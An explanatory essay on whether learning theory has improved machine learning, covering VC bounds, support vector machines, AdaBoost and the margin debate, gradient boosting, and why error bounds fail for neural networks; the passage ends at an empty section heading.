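# Does learning theory improve the performance and interpretability of machine learning?

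## What learning theory is and what would count as a payoff

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when and why a model trained on examples performs well on new ones. A model is any program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from data. Early theorists wanted to know which functions a simple model could represent. Statistical learning theory, which Vapnik (1999) dates to the late 1960s in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, studies how far conclusions drawn from a finite sample of examples hold for the rest. The success of neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, then led theorists to study the training process itself.

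Researchers disagree about how much learning theory has helped the people who build models. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they concede that practitioners found most of their training methods by trial and error and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of the field. They think theory already helps with some tasks, including dividing a computing budget and using experiments on small models to tune large ones. To judge these claims, we need to know what a theoretical result looks like and what counts as helping.

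### Training error, test error and the gap between them

*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, introduces the subject with a spam filter, which also illustrates the basic quantities. Suppose a user has marked 10,000 emails as spam or not spam. A crude program memorises the spam and throws out a new email only if it exactly matches a stored one. Its training error, the share of the 10,000 emails that it labels wrongly, is zero. But spammers rarely send exactly the same message twice, so the program lets nearly all new spam through. If half of all incoming mail is spam, its test error, the share of new emails that it would label wrongly, is close to 50%. The generalisation gap is the difference between test error and training error, here almost 50 percentage points.

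A better program looks for ten words. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words that appear in a message, and labels the message spam if the total passes a threshold. Training chooses the weights and the threshold. This filter will get some of the 10,000 emails wrong, since no ten words sort all mail perfectly, but a word that indicated spam last month will probably indicate it next month too.

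The learner's hypothesis class is the set of all filters it could end up with, one for every choice of weights and threshold. Choosing a class means making an assumption about the world before seeing the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point to a theorem that every learner needs some assumption of this kind. With a stronger assumption, the learner needs fewer examples but does worse if the assumption is wrong.

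### A VC bound, worked through

A filter fixed in advance would have nearly the same error on 10,000 emails as on all future mail, for the same reason that a large opinion poll comes close to the election result. But a learner searches through many filters and keeps the one with the lowest error on those emails, and with enough candidates, some bad filter will do well on them by luck.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the standard way to limit that luck. A filter whose true error exceeds ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is no more than e^(−εN), of making no mistakes on N independent emails. If the class holds |H| filters, the chance that at least one such filter makes no mistakes on those emails is at most |H|e^(−εN). Setting this bound equal to a tolerated failure rate δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any filter that makes no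 training mistakes has a true error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/N.

The error bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it can stay small even for a large class. For example, there are 2^10 = 1,024 filters that flag a message if it contains any word from a chosen subset of the ten. With 10,000 emails and 95% confidence, a filter from this class that fits the training mail perfectly has a true error of at most about 0.1%. A related bound doesn't require a perfect fit, and it limits the gap between training error and true error to no more than about 2.3 percentage points for every filter in the class.

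The weighted filter is harder to analyse because its weights can take infinitely many values, which makes ln|H| infinite. Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways in which the class can label a given set of emails, so two filters that agree on every email in the set count as one. A class "shatters" a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in a plane, with one label on each side, can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is three. In general, linear rules on n features have VC dimension n + 1, so the ten-word filter has VC dimension 11.

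Once the number of emails exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings the filter can produce grows only polynomially with the number of emails. On 10,000 emails, the weighted filter can produce at most about 10^37 labellings, out of roughly 10^3010 possible ones. The count is finite again, so the earlier argument works with some extra technical steps.

Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives a common form of the result. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training examples, every rule in a class of VC dimension h, trained on N examples, satisfies

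test error ≤ training error + √( [ h(ln(2N/h) + 1) − ln(η/4) ] / N ).

For h = 11, N = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the logarithm of 2N/h is about 7.51, so the first term in the square brackets is 11 × 8.51 ≈ 93.6. The second term adds about 4.4. Dividing the total of 97.9 by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.099. With 95% confidence, the generalisation gap is at most about 0.10, so a filter that mislabels 2% of its training mail will mislabel no more than about 12% of new mail.

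That figure depends on the version of the bound. The one in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) has larger constants and gives about 0.27 for the same filter. More data lower the limit slowly. With a million emails, Burges's form gives about 0.012. With a thousand words instead of ten, and still 10,000 emails, it gives 0.63, which is nearly useless. Once h exceeds about 0.37 N, the limit passes 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out.

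The guarantee's great strength is that it holds for any distribution of emails. But it assumes that training and future emails are drawn independently from the same distribution, and a spammer who studies the filter and changes vocabulary breaks that assumption. The guarantee is also only an upper limit. Burges gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example. This rule often works well, even though its VC dimension is infinite and the bound therefore gives no guarantee. Burges also describes a family of rules based on a sine wave that has one adjustable parameter and infinite VC dimension, so the VC dimension is not simply the number of parameters.

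A more practical objection is that anyone can measure a filter's error by testing it on fresh emails. With 10,000 of them, the measured error lies within about 0.014 of the true error at 95% confidence. This is much tighter than 0.10 and requires no knowledge of the hypothesis class. *Multivariate Analysis from a Statistical Point of View* sensibly concludes that a separate test sample is the better way to assess a model, and that the bound is useful for designing learning algorithms. So if VC theory helps, it should help in designing those algorithms.

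### Four kinds of theory

VC bounds are the classic example of a worst-case theory. They cover every distribution of data and every rule in the class, including rules that no sensible training procedure would pick. Vapnik shows that this pessimism is partly unavoidable. If a learner picks the rule with the lowest training error, whether it is guaranteed to reach the best rule in the class, given enough data, depends on how the worst function in the class behaves.

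Average-case theories of training dynamics try to predict what will typically happen, without guaranteeing it. Training a neural network usually means gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a numerical measure of error on the training examples. Theorists write equations for how the weights change and solve them in simplified cases. One such case is the deep linear network, a many-layered network without the nonlinear steps that give ordinary networks their power. In the solution, the network learns one component of its task after another, starting with the strongest correlations between input and output. Experimenters have similarly seen ordinary networks learn simpler functions first. Simon and colleagues call this programme "learning mechanics" and want it judged by how closely its quantitative predictions match experiments.

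Researchers find fitted empirical laws by training many models, plotting the results and looking for a simple curve. The best known are scaling laws, formulas that give a model's loss as a function of its size, its data or its computing budget. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents in these formulas from first principles, and some readers will hesitate to call them theory. Simon and colleagues liken them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people used long before anyone could derive them. They belong in the comparison because they make numerical predictions that can fail, but a fitted curve's success does not show that any particular derivation of it is correct.

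Bayesian theories based on the geometry of the loss treat it as the height of a landscape, with one point for each possible setting of the weights. They spread probability over the whole landscape, with more where the loss is low. A broad valley can receive much more probability than a narrow one of equal depth because it contains far more settings. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, applies this analysis to models such as neural networks, in which many different weights produce the same behaviour. Researchers who use the theory hope to describe training as a series of abrupt moves between such regions. Actual training follows a single path and does not sample the landscape in this way, so researchers have to test by experiment how well the Bayesian analysis describes it.

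### What "performance" and "interpretability" mean here

Better performance can mean lower error on new data, or the same error with less computing, less data or fewer trial runs. The two are partly interchangeable, since a developer who saves a tenth of the computing needed for training can use it to train a bigger model. It still helps to distinguish them, because a theory might save weeks of tuning without making the final model more accurate than patient trial and error would. A fair comparison therefore holds either the error or the resources fixed and compares the other.

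"Interpretability" also covers two different things. The ten-word spam filter is interpretable because a person can read all eleven of its numbers and easily see what each one does. A large neural network can't be read this way, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal parts and steps by which it computes its outputs. Their account is a hypothesis about the network and may be wrong, whereas someone who reads the spam filter is looking at the model itself. Theory would help with readable models by showing when using one loses no accuracy. For large networks, it would have to supply measurements or test assumptions that interpretability researchers now take on trust, such as the idea that each concept in a network corresponds to a direction in the space of its internal activity.

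### Three ways theory can help

The clearest payoff is a method derived from theory. According to Vapnik, statistical learning theory was purely theoretical until the 1990s, when it led to a new type of learning algorithm, support vector machines. It is fairly easy to credit the theory in such a case, because it came first and shaped the method.

Theory can also explain an existing method well enough to improve it. Gradient descent on large datasets usually processes the data in batches, and practitioners had a rule of thumb that when the batch size doubles, the learning rate, which sets the length of each step, should double too. Simon and colleagues recount that theorists recovered this rule by modelling training as a continuous motion with random noise. Later work extended the analysis to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step separately for each weight, and concluded that the learning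 rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. With a batch four times as large, the old rule multiplies the learning rate by four and the new one by two, a difference that practitioners can act on and experimenters can check.

Lastly, theory can save people from trying an approach by showing that it cannot work. The central example, which Zhao presents, is that a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable without assumptions about the data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If a class can shatter arbitrarily large sets, meaning that it can fit every possible labelling of them, then the labels already seen do not constrain the rest, and no algorithm can do better than guess. This result does not rule out learning on particular distributions. Nearest-neighbour rules have infinite VC dimension but still work in practice, because real data are rarely as hard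 to learn from as the theorem allows.

A theory that only explains a method already in use is weaker evidence than any of these. The method worked before the explanation existed, so the explanation can't be credited with its success. A good fit is also easy to achieve, since the theorist knew the answer and could choose assumptions that led to it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that anything a network does always has a narrow, low-level description that explains it perfectly but teaches no general principle. Correctly predicting data nobody has yet seen is much harder. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) treats such predictions as the main test of a theory's accuracy, and criticizes AI researchers for rarely stating before training what they expect a model to do.

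Simon and colleagues reasonably defend theories that arrive after the technology they explain. Steam engines came before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before a mature aerodynamics, and nobody now thinks those theories useless. But engineers came to value aerodynamics because it improved later aircraft. An explanation in machine learning can likewise count as a payoff once someone uses it to build something better or to make a prediction that could have failed.

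## Support vector machines and boosting: algorithms derived from error bounds

Of all widely used algorithms, support vector machines and boosting have the best claim to have come from learning theory. Both became leading methods in the 1990s, and programmers still use descendants of boosting on tabular data.

### Limiting capacity with a margin

The VC bound suggests designing a learner to keep the sum of the training error and the capacity penalty small, a principle Vapnik called structural risk minimisation. For linear rules, this seems to mean using few features, because each one adds to the VC dimension. Statisticians had long given similar advice. As Cortes and Vapnik (1995) recall in *Support-Vector Networks*, Ronald Fisher recommended linear rules in 1936 even when a quadratic rule was correct. With n features, a quadratic rule has on the order of n² parameters, too many to estimate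 reliably from a small sample.

Vapnik found another way to limit capacity. A linear spam filter treats each email as a point in space, with one coordinate for each feature, and separates spam from other mail with a flat boundary. If one boundary separates the two groups, infinitely many do, and Vapnik chose the one farthest from the nearest points. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary on the correct side, so this choice maximizes the smallest margin.

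Requiring a wide margin shrinks the hypothesis class, much as a thick slab fits between a set of points in fewer ways than a thin sheet. If all the points lie in a ball of radius R, the linear rules that keep every point at least ρ away from the boundary have a VC dimension of at most R²/ρ² + 1, however many features there are. With R = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 101. Burges's form of the VC bound then gives a generalisation gap of at most 0.25 for 10,000 emails, which is loose but would be no worse for a filter with a billion features.

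The argument is flawed because the VC bound applies to a class that the learner fixes before seeing the data, and the width of the margin is not known until afterwards. John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues later proved bounds that use the margin measured on the training examples.

### The optimisation problem

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, turned the widest-margin idea into a practical program. Their classifier computes w · x + b, where x is the list of an example's features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. It flags an email as spam if the result is positive. Give spam the label y = +1 and other mail y = −1. Doubling w and b changes no decision, so we can fix the scale by requiring y(w · x + b) = 1 for the emails closest to the boundary. Their distance from it is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.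 The widest margin therefore comes from the shortest weight vector that still separates the data:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This is a quadratic programming problem, which standard numerical software could already solve. It has a single best solution, whereas training a neural network can produce different solutions depending on the starting weights.

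In the solution, w is a weighted sum of the support vectors, which are training examples that lie exactly at the margin. Removing any other example doesn't change the boundary. Suppose we remove one of the N training examples, retrain, test the new classifier on the removed example, and repeat this for all N. The classifier can misclassify the removed example only if it was a support vector, so the share of mistakes is at most the number of support vectors divided by N. Averaged over training sets, this share equals the expected test error of a classifier trained on N − 1 examples. That error is therefore at most the average number of support vectors divided by N, regardless of the number of features.

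This made it reasonable to use a very large number of features. A flat boundary can't separate points inside a circle from points outside it, but it can once the learner adds the squares of the coordinates as extra features. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Cortes and Vapnik estimated about a billion features for fourth-degree products of the pixels in a 16 × 16 image.

The kernel trick avoids building these features. The optimisation uses the examples only through dot products between pairs of them, and a dot product in the larger space can be cheap to compute. For two-dimensional points x and z,

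(x · z)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²,

which is the dot product of (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) and (z₁², √2z₁z₂, z₂²). Squaring one number therefore gives the same answer as constructing both longer vectors and comparing them. A function that computes a dot product in another space in this way is a kernel. The kernel (x · z + 1)⁴ covers every product of up to four pixels for little more than the cost of one ordinary dot product.

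The 1992 method worked only if some boundary in the larger space separated the training data perfectly. Cortes and Vapnik removed this restriction with the soft margin. They gave each example a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short of the required margin. In the form most people now use, the problem becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Raising C puts more weight on avoiding training errors and less on a wide margin. The error bound doesn't supply the value of C, so users normally choose it by trying several. Ideally the learner would minimise the number of errors, but that problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Cortes and Vapnik therefore minimised the total slack instead.

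Parts of the support vector machine are also slightly older than statistical learning theory, which dates from the late 1960s. Cortes and Vapnik date the widest-margin boundary to 1965 and cite work with kernels from 1964. Capacity theory gave researchers a reason to combine them. Anyone who counted parameters would have rejected a rule with a billion weights and a few thousand training examples. The margin and support-vector arguments implied that such a rule could generalise, and Guyon, Boser and Vapnik showed in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers* that high-order polynomial classifiers did learn well from small amounts of data. On that basis, it seems fair to call the support vector machine a theory-derived method.

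### Handwritten digits

AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Vapnik worked, also had one of the leading neural network groups, so the new method had strong competition from the start. Cortes and Vapnik used 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images of digits from US mail. They trained one classifier per digit and chose the digit whose classifier gave the highest output. A linear version mislabelled 12.0% of the test images, the second-degree version 4.7%, and versions of degree three to seven between 4.2% and 4.4%. The best two-layer neural network had an error of 6.6%, and LeNet 1, a five-layer network designed for images, had 5.1%. Decision trees, which classify by applying a series of tests to the features, mislabelled 16% to 17%, and people mislabelled 2.5%.

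As the polynomial degree rose from two to seven, the number of features grew from about 33,000 to about 10¹⁶, but the average number of support vectors per classifier rose only from 127 to 190 and the error hardly changed. The support-vector guarantee also gave an informative limit on the error. Cortes and Vapnik divided the observed number of support vectors by the number of training images and got a limit of no more than 3% for each single-digit classifier, while the measured errors were no more than 1.5%.

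The lead over LeNet 1 was less secure. The difference of 0.8 percentage points amounts to 16 of the 2,000 images, and the standard error of each measured rate is nearly half a percentage point. Cortes and Vapnik had also centred, straightened and smoothed the images before training, which gave the classifier some help with variation in handwriting.

*Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reported a larger comparison, using the 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images now known as MNIST. The support vector machine and LeNet 4 both had an error rate of 1.1%, compared with 1.7% for LeNet 1, a smaller predecessor of LeNet 4. LeNet 5 reached 0.9% and a committee of three LeNet 4 networks reached 0.7%, but both were also trained on distorted copies of the training images.

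LeCun and colleagues found the support vector machine's accuracy remarkable because, unlike the LeNet networks, it had no knowledge of image geometry built into its design. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have changed its accuracy. But it took about two seconds to read a digit on a workstation of the time and needed 11 megabytes of memory, while LeNet 4 took 0.03 seconds and needed 0.07 megabytes. LeCun and colleagues expected the networks' advantage in speed and memory to grow as datasets grew.

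Capacity theory also had some influence on the networks. The group measured how training and test error changed with the number of examples, used these measurements to estimate the capacity of different learners, and concluded that LeNet 1 was too small for the data. This analysis, along with many experiments and the study of individual errors, led to LeNet 4 and LeNet 5. Theory had more influence on the committee that won the comparison, since its design came from a proof about weak learners.

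### From weak learners to strong ones

In 1988, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every weak learner can, in principle, be turned into a strong one. A weak learner is an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing. For any weighting of the examples, it finds a rule with an error of at most ½ − γ, where γ is a fixed positive number. A strong learner can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, given enough data.

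Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that weak classifiers can be combined into an accurate one. His method first trains a classifier A in the usual way. It then trains B on examples of which A gets half right and half wrong, so that B has to learn something A missed. Finally, it trains C on examples where A and B disagree, and the three take a majority vote. If each has an error of at most p on its own examples, the vote has an error of at most 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.4 this is 0.352, a small gain. But each of the three classifiers can itself be built as a vote of three, and after six levels the bound falls to about 0.2%, with 3⁶ = 729 weak classifiers in the vote.

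Harris Drucker and colleagues turned the three-classifier step into a practical method for neural networks, and LeCun's group used it for the committee that reached 0.7% error. The method needed a lot of data, because a network with 1% error makes too few mistakes to fill a training set for the next one. The group therefore had to generate distorted digits.

### AdaBoost

Yoav Freund and Schapire's AdaBoost, which won them the Gödel Prize in 2003, replaced the nested votes with a single sequence. It also removed the need to know the weak learner's accuracy in advance. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, sets out the steps:

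1. Give each of the N training examples the weight 1/N.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a rule hₜ, whose answers are +1 or −1.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong, and call the total εₜ.
4. Give the rule a voting weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ), so that more accurate rules have more say.
5. Multiply the weight of each example that hₜ got wrong by e^(αₜ) and of each one it got right by e^(−αₜ), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
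6. Return to step 2. After T rounds, classify new examples by the weighted vote of all T rules.

Suppose a rule has 40% error. Its voting weight is ½ ln 1.5, or about 0.20. Boosting multiplies the weights of the examples the rule got wrong by about 1.22 and the weights of the others by about 0.82. Both groups then have the same total weight, so the rule is no better than a coin toss on the reweighted data, and the weak learner has to find a different one.

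A short argument shows how quickly the training error falls. Let F(x) be the weighted sum of the votes on example x. If the vote is wrong, yF(x) is zero or negative, so e^(−yF(x)) is at least 1. The share of training errors is therefore no larger than the average of e^(−yF(x)) over the training set. That average turns out to equal the product of the rescaling factors from step 5, one for each round. With the voting weight from step 4, which makes the factor as small as possible, each equals 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)). Write γₜ = ½ − εₜ for the rule's edge over guessing. The factor becomes √(1 − 4γₜ²), which is at most e^(−2γₜ²), and so

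training error ≤ exp(−2 Σγₜ²).

Weak learners with 40% error have an edge of 0.1, so the limit on training error after T rounds is e^(−0.02T). This limit falls below 1% after about 230 rounds and below 1 in 10,000 after 461. With 10,000 training emails, the vote then makes no training mistakes.

The proof assumes that the weak learner keeps its edge as the weights shift towards the hardest examples. If some of those examples have wrong labels, or the rules are too simple for them, the edge may shrink towards zero and the training error may stop falling.

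AdaBoost is a clear example of theory producing a method. An abstract question led to a proof that contained an algorithm, and AdaBoost, a better algorithm with the same purpose, followed within a few years. Freund and Schapire chose its formula for the voting weights because of the error bound.

### Why more rounds often helped

Theory was less successful at predicting how AdaBoost would behave on new data. Freund and Schapire had derived a standard bound on the generalisation gap that grows roughly as √(Td/N), where T is the number of boosting rounds, d is the VC dimension of the class of weak rules, and N is the number of training examples. More rounds make the vote more complex and the bound larger, which implied that boosting should be stopped early.

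Experiments contradicted this. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, boosted decision trees on a dataset of printed letters. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. AdaBoost reached zero training error after five trees, with a test error of 8.4%. The test error kept falling, to 3.1% after 1,000 trees, when the combined classifier had more than two million nodes. Between rounds 5 and 1,000, the penalty in Freund and Schapire's bound grew by a factor of about 14.

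Schapire and colleagues explained the result with margins. In a vote whose weights add up to 1, an example's margin is the total weight of votes for the correct label minus the largest total for any wrong label. It ranges from −1, when every rule votes for the same wrong label, to +1, when every rule is right. Training error depends only on whether each margin is positive, so it doesn't reflect further increases. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training letters had margins below 0.5, but none did after 100 rounds, as AdaBoost kept concentrating on letters it had classified correctly with small margins.

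They then proved that, with high probability and for every threshold θ above zero, the test error is at most the share of training examples with margins of θ or less, plus a term that grows roughly as √(d/(Nθ²)). This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. If the full vote is lopsided, a small committee drawn at random from the 1,000 trees, in proportion to their voting weights, will nearly always give the same answer, just as a small poll is enough to predict a landslide. A large vote with wide margins therefore behaves like a small committee, and there are far fewer small committees for the learner to search through.

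AdaBoost is also guaranteed to widen the margins. According to a result that Høgsgaard derives from earlier work, AdaBoost with a weak learner of edge γ gives each of N training examples a margin above γ/2 after ln(N)/γ² rounds. With an edge of 0.1 and 10,000 examples, every margin is above 0.05 after about 920 rounds.

But Schapire and colleagues admitted that their bounds were too loose for practical numerical predictions. The margin theory was also devised to explain curves that others had already published, so it still needed a test that it could fail. Leo Breiman, a statistician who had helped to invent one of the standard decision tree methods, soon provided one.

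### The arc-gv dispute

Breiman reasoned that if wide margins cause low test error, an algorithm that widens them further should do better. In 1999 he modified AdaBoost's voting weights to produce arc-gv, which pushes the smallest margin in the training set towards its largest possible value. He also proved a bound, based on the smallest margin, that was tighter than Schapire and colleagues' bound. In his experiments arc-gv produced wider margins than AdaBoost, but its test error was higher on almost every dataset. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was in serious doubt.

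Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the main finding. They then looked at the trees. Breiman had tried to keep complexity equal by giving every tree 16 leaves, but a tree with 16 leaves can be shallow and bushy or deep and narrow. Arc-gv had built deeper trees, which rely on longer chains of questions and can fit more specialised patterns. Their averages over ten trials of 500 rounds were as follows:

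| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv (%) | Smallest margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Gene splicing | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

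The margin bound depends on the complexity of the individual rules as well as the margins, so deeper trees could explain arc-gv's poor results. Reyzin and Schapire also found that the gap between test and training error for single trees was larger with arc-gv on all five datasets. But the explanation fits some datasets better than others. For the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv's trees were only 0.06 levels deeper than AdaBoost's and their gap was 2.0 points compared with 1.9, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly double.

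To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire switched to decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. AdaBoost had a slightly lower test error on four of the five datasets, but arc-gv no longer had wider margins overall. On the breast cancer data, arc-gv's average margin was 0.07, compared with 0.27 for AdaBoost, because it had raised the smallest margins by lowering others. The margin bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, so it gave no reason to expect a lower test error from arc-gv.

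This reply defended the theory but did not really test it. A decisive experiment would need rules of equal complexity and an algorithm that gives uniformly wider margins. Reyzin and Schapire could not find such a case and left open whether one exists.

Breiman's bound, which is based on the smallest margin, was tighter than the 1998 bound of Schapire and colleagues. This made it harder to argue that the smallest margin was the wrong thing to measure. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, proved a bound that uses the same quantities as the 1998 one but is tighter than Breiman's. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first margin bound for finite sets of rules that cannot be improved by more than constant factors.

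Høgsgaard settled the matter for AdaBoost itself in July 2026, with a proof whose central idea came from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. Up to constant factors, and over a wide range of sample sizes, the best general guarantee on AdaBoost's test error is

d ln(Nγ²/d)/(Nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/N,

where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. For 10,000 examples, an edge of 0.1 and weak rules of VC dimension 11, the first term is 0.24. The constant in the proof is at least 10, however, so at this sample size the guarantee is vacuous.

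The best possible boosting method avoids the logarithm in this formula, so AdaBoost needs somewhat more data than necessary on the hardest distributions. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers reaches the optimum in expected error. This new algorithm is derived from a margin bound, but its proven advantage is a better worst-case rate, which may not carry over to ordinary data.

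### Gradient-boosted trees

The boosting programs in common use today came from a different interpretation of AdaBoost. Around 2000, as Gao and Zhou recount, Jerome Friedman and colleagues showed that AdaBoost is a form of stagewise optimisation. Each round adds one rule to a running sum to reduce the average of e^(−yF(x)), without changing the earlier rules. This interpretation treats that average, which is the quantity from the training-error proof, as a loss. The procedure also works with other losses, and statisticians soon used them instead.

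Gradient boosting is the general version. Suppose the task is to predict house prices with squared-error loss. The program starts with a constant guess, such as the average price. It computes how far each prediction falls short of the true price, trains a small tree to predict these shortfalls, and adds a fraction of the tree's output, called the step size, to the current prediction. If a house is worth £260,000 and the current prediction is £200,000, the shortfall is £60,000. If the tree estimates the shortfall at £50,000 and the step size is 0.1, the prediction rises to £205,000. The program then computes new shortfalls and trains another tree. For other losses, it replaces the shortfall with the direction in which a small change to the prediction would reduce the loss fastest.

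Much of this owes nothing to Kearns and Valiant's question or to error bounds. Decision trees developed separately. The gradient view came from statisticians analysing an algorithm that already worked, and gradient boosting does not use the weak-learning assumption. Engineers contributed much of the speed of modern versions, for example by sorting feature values into bins so that the program checks fewer possible splits. The theory of weak learning produced AdaBoost, with its long sequence of simple rules, each trained to correct the errors of the sum so far. Statisticians might have arrived at gradient boosting without AdaBoost, since they already knew about stagewise fitting, but they got there by studying it.

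The main boosting programs are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Høgsgaard (2026) describes them as the modern boosting methods for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as customer records) and gives the example of applications that need each individual prediction quickly. This example supports using them for their speed, but it doesn't show whether they are also more accurate than newer neural models for tables.

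These programs also reopened the argument about margins. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, trained AdaBoost and LightGBM on four datasets, with trees of the same size. On a forest-cover dataset, the average margin was 0.17 for AdaBoost and 0.03 for LightGBM. According to the existing bounds, AdaBoost should have generalised much better, but its test error was 3.3% and LightGBM's was 2.9%. LightGBM also had lower error on the other three datasets. Reyzin and Schapire's defence does not explain these results, because LightGBM's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's on the three large datasets.

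Grønlund and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the size of the votes. Each AdaBoost tree votes +1 or −1 on every example. A typical LightGBM tree changes a few predictions a lot and the rest very little, and only about 1 in 5,000 of the outputs they recorded was close to the maximum size. If one tree correctly votes +1 on an example and the next 99 vote 0, the margin falls from 1 to 0.01, although no tree has voted for the wrong class.

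They proved a new bound that takes the size of the votes into account. It is never worse than the bound it refines, apart from constant factors, and it ranks the two algorithms in the right order on all four datasets. Since they designed it after seeing the discrepancy, this agreement is weak evidence that they found the cause. As a more demanding check, they suggest building a boosting algorithm that optimises the new quantity directly and seeing whether its test error is lower.

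## Why error bounds have not guided the design of neural networks

Error bounds shaped support vector machines and AdaBoost, but they have had little influence on how engineers design neural networks. The VC bound is useless for networks of ordinary size, and theorists' proposed replacements also have problems.

### A million weights and 50,000 images

Consider a network with a million weights, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The VC bound applies to yes-or-no rules, so suppose the task is to tell animals from vehicles.

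*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on any n different points with d coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. If the network has a million weights, then 2n + 3,072 = 1,000,000 and n = 498,464. The network can therefore fit any labels on that many different images, so its VC dimension is at least 498,464.

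Burges's form of the bound does not apply here, because it assumes that the VC dimension is below 2N. The proof behind it counts the ways in which the class can label 2N examples, and this network can produce all 2^100,000 labellings of 100,000 images. If we put that count into the bound, the limit on the generalisation gap is

√( [100,000 ln 2 + 4.4] / 50,000 ) ≈ 1.18,

or 118 percentage points, which is vacuous. The limit would fall below 1 with about 1.3 million images and reach 0.10 only with about 420 million.

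The bound also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, but experiments show otherwise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a 2015 study in which test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly.

### Networks that fit random labels

Capacity theory could still give an informative bound if training used only a small part of this capacity. The bound would then need to cover only the small set of simple functions that gradient descent can reach. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label while keeping the images, networks and training settings the same. Random labels have no relation to the images, so training should have stalled if it could only reach simple functions.

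A small version of the image network Inception, with 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels, and training took only a little longer than usual. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it also fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 85.8%. Other networks behaved similarly, and they could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

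The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same network, images and algorithm, but the generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. A bound calculated only from what the runs have in common must hold for both, so it can't be lower than 90 points for either. This rules out VC dimension as an explanation of the smaller gap. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a hypothesis class can fit random labels, and uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change an algorithm's output.

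Another popular explanation was regularisation, adjusting the training to discourage complicated solutions. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off on ImageNet with true labels, test accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. So regularisation helps, but it can't be the main reason networks generalise.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular solution training finds. Bounds for boosting had used margins in this way, and the size of the weights, measured by their norm, was an obvious candidate for networks. But Zhang and colleagues found that a solution with a larger norm can have a lower test error. They fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a kernel method and got a test error of 1.2%. When they passed the images through a wavelet filter first, the error fell to 0.6%, although the norm of the solution rose from about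 220 to 390.

### The argument against uniform convergence

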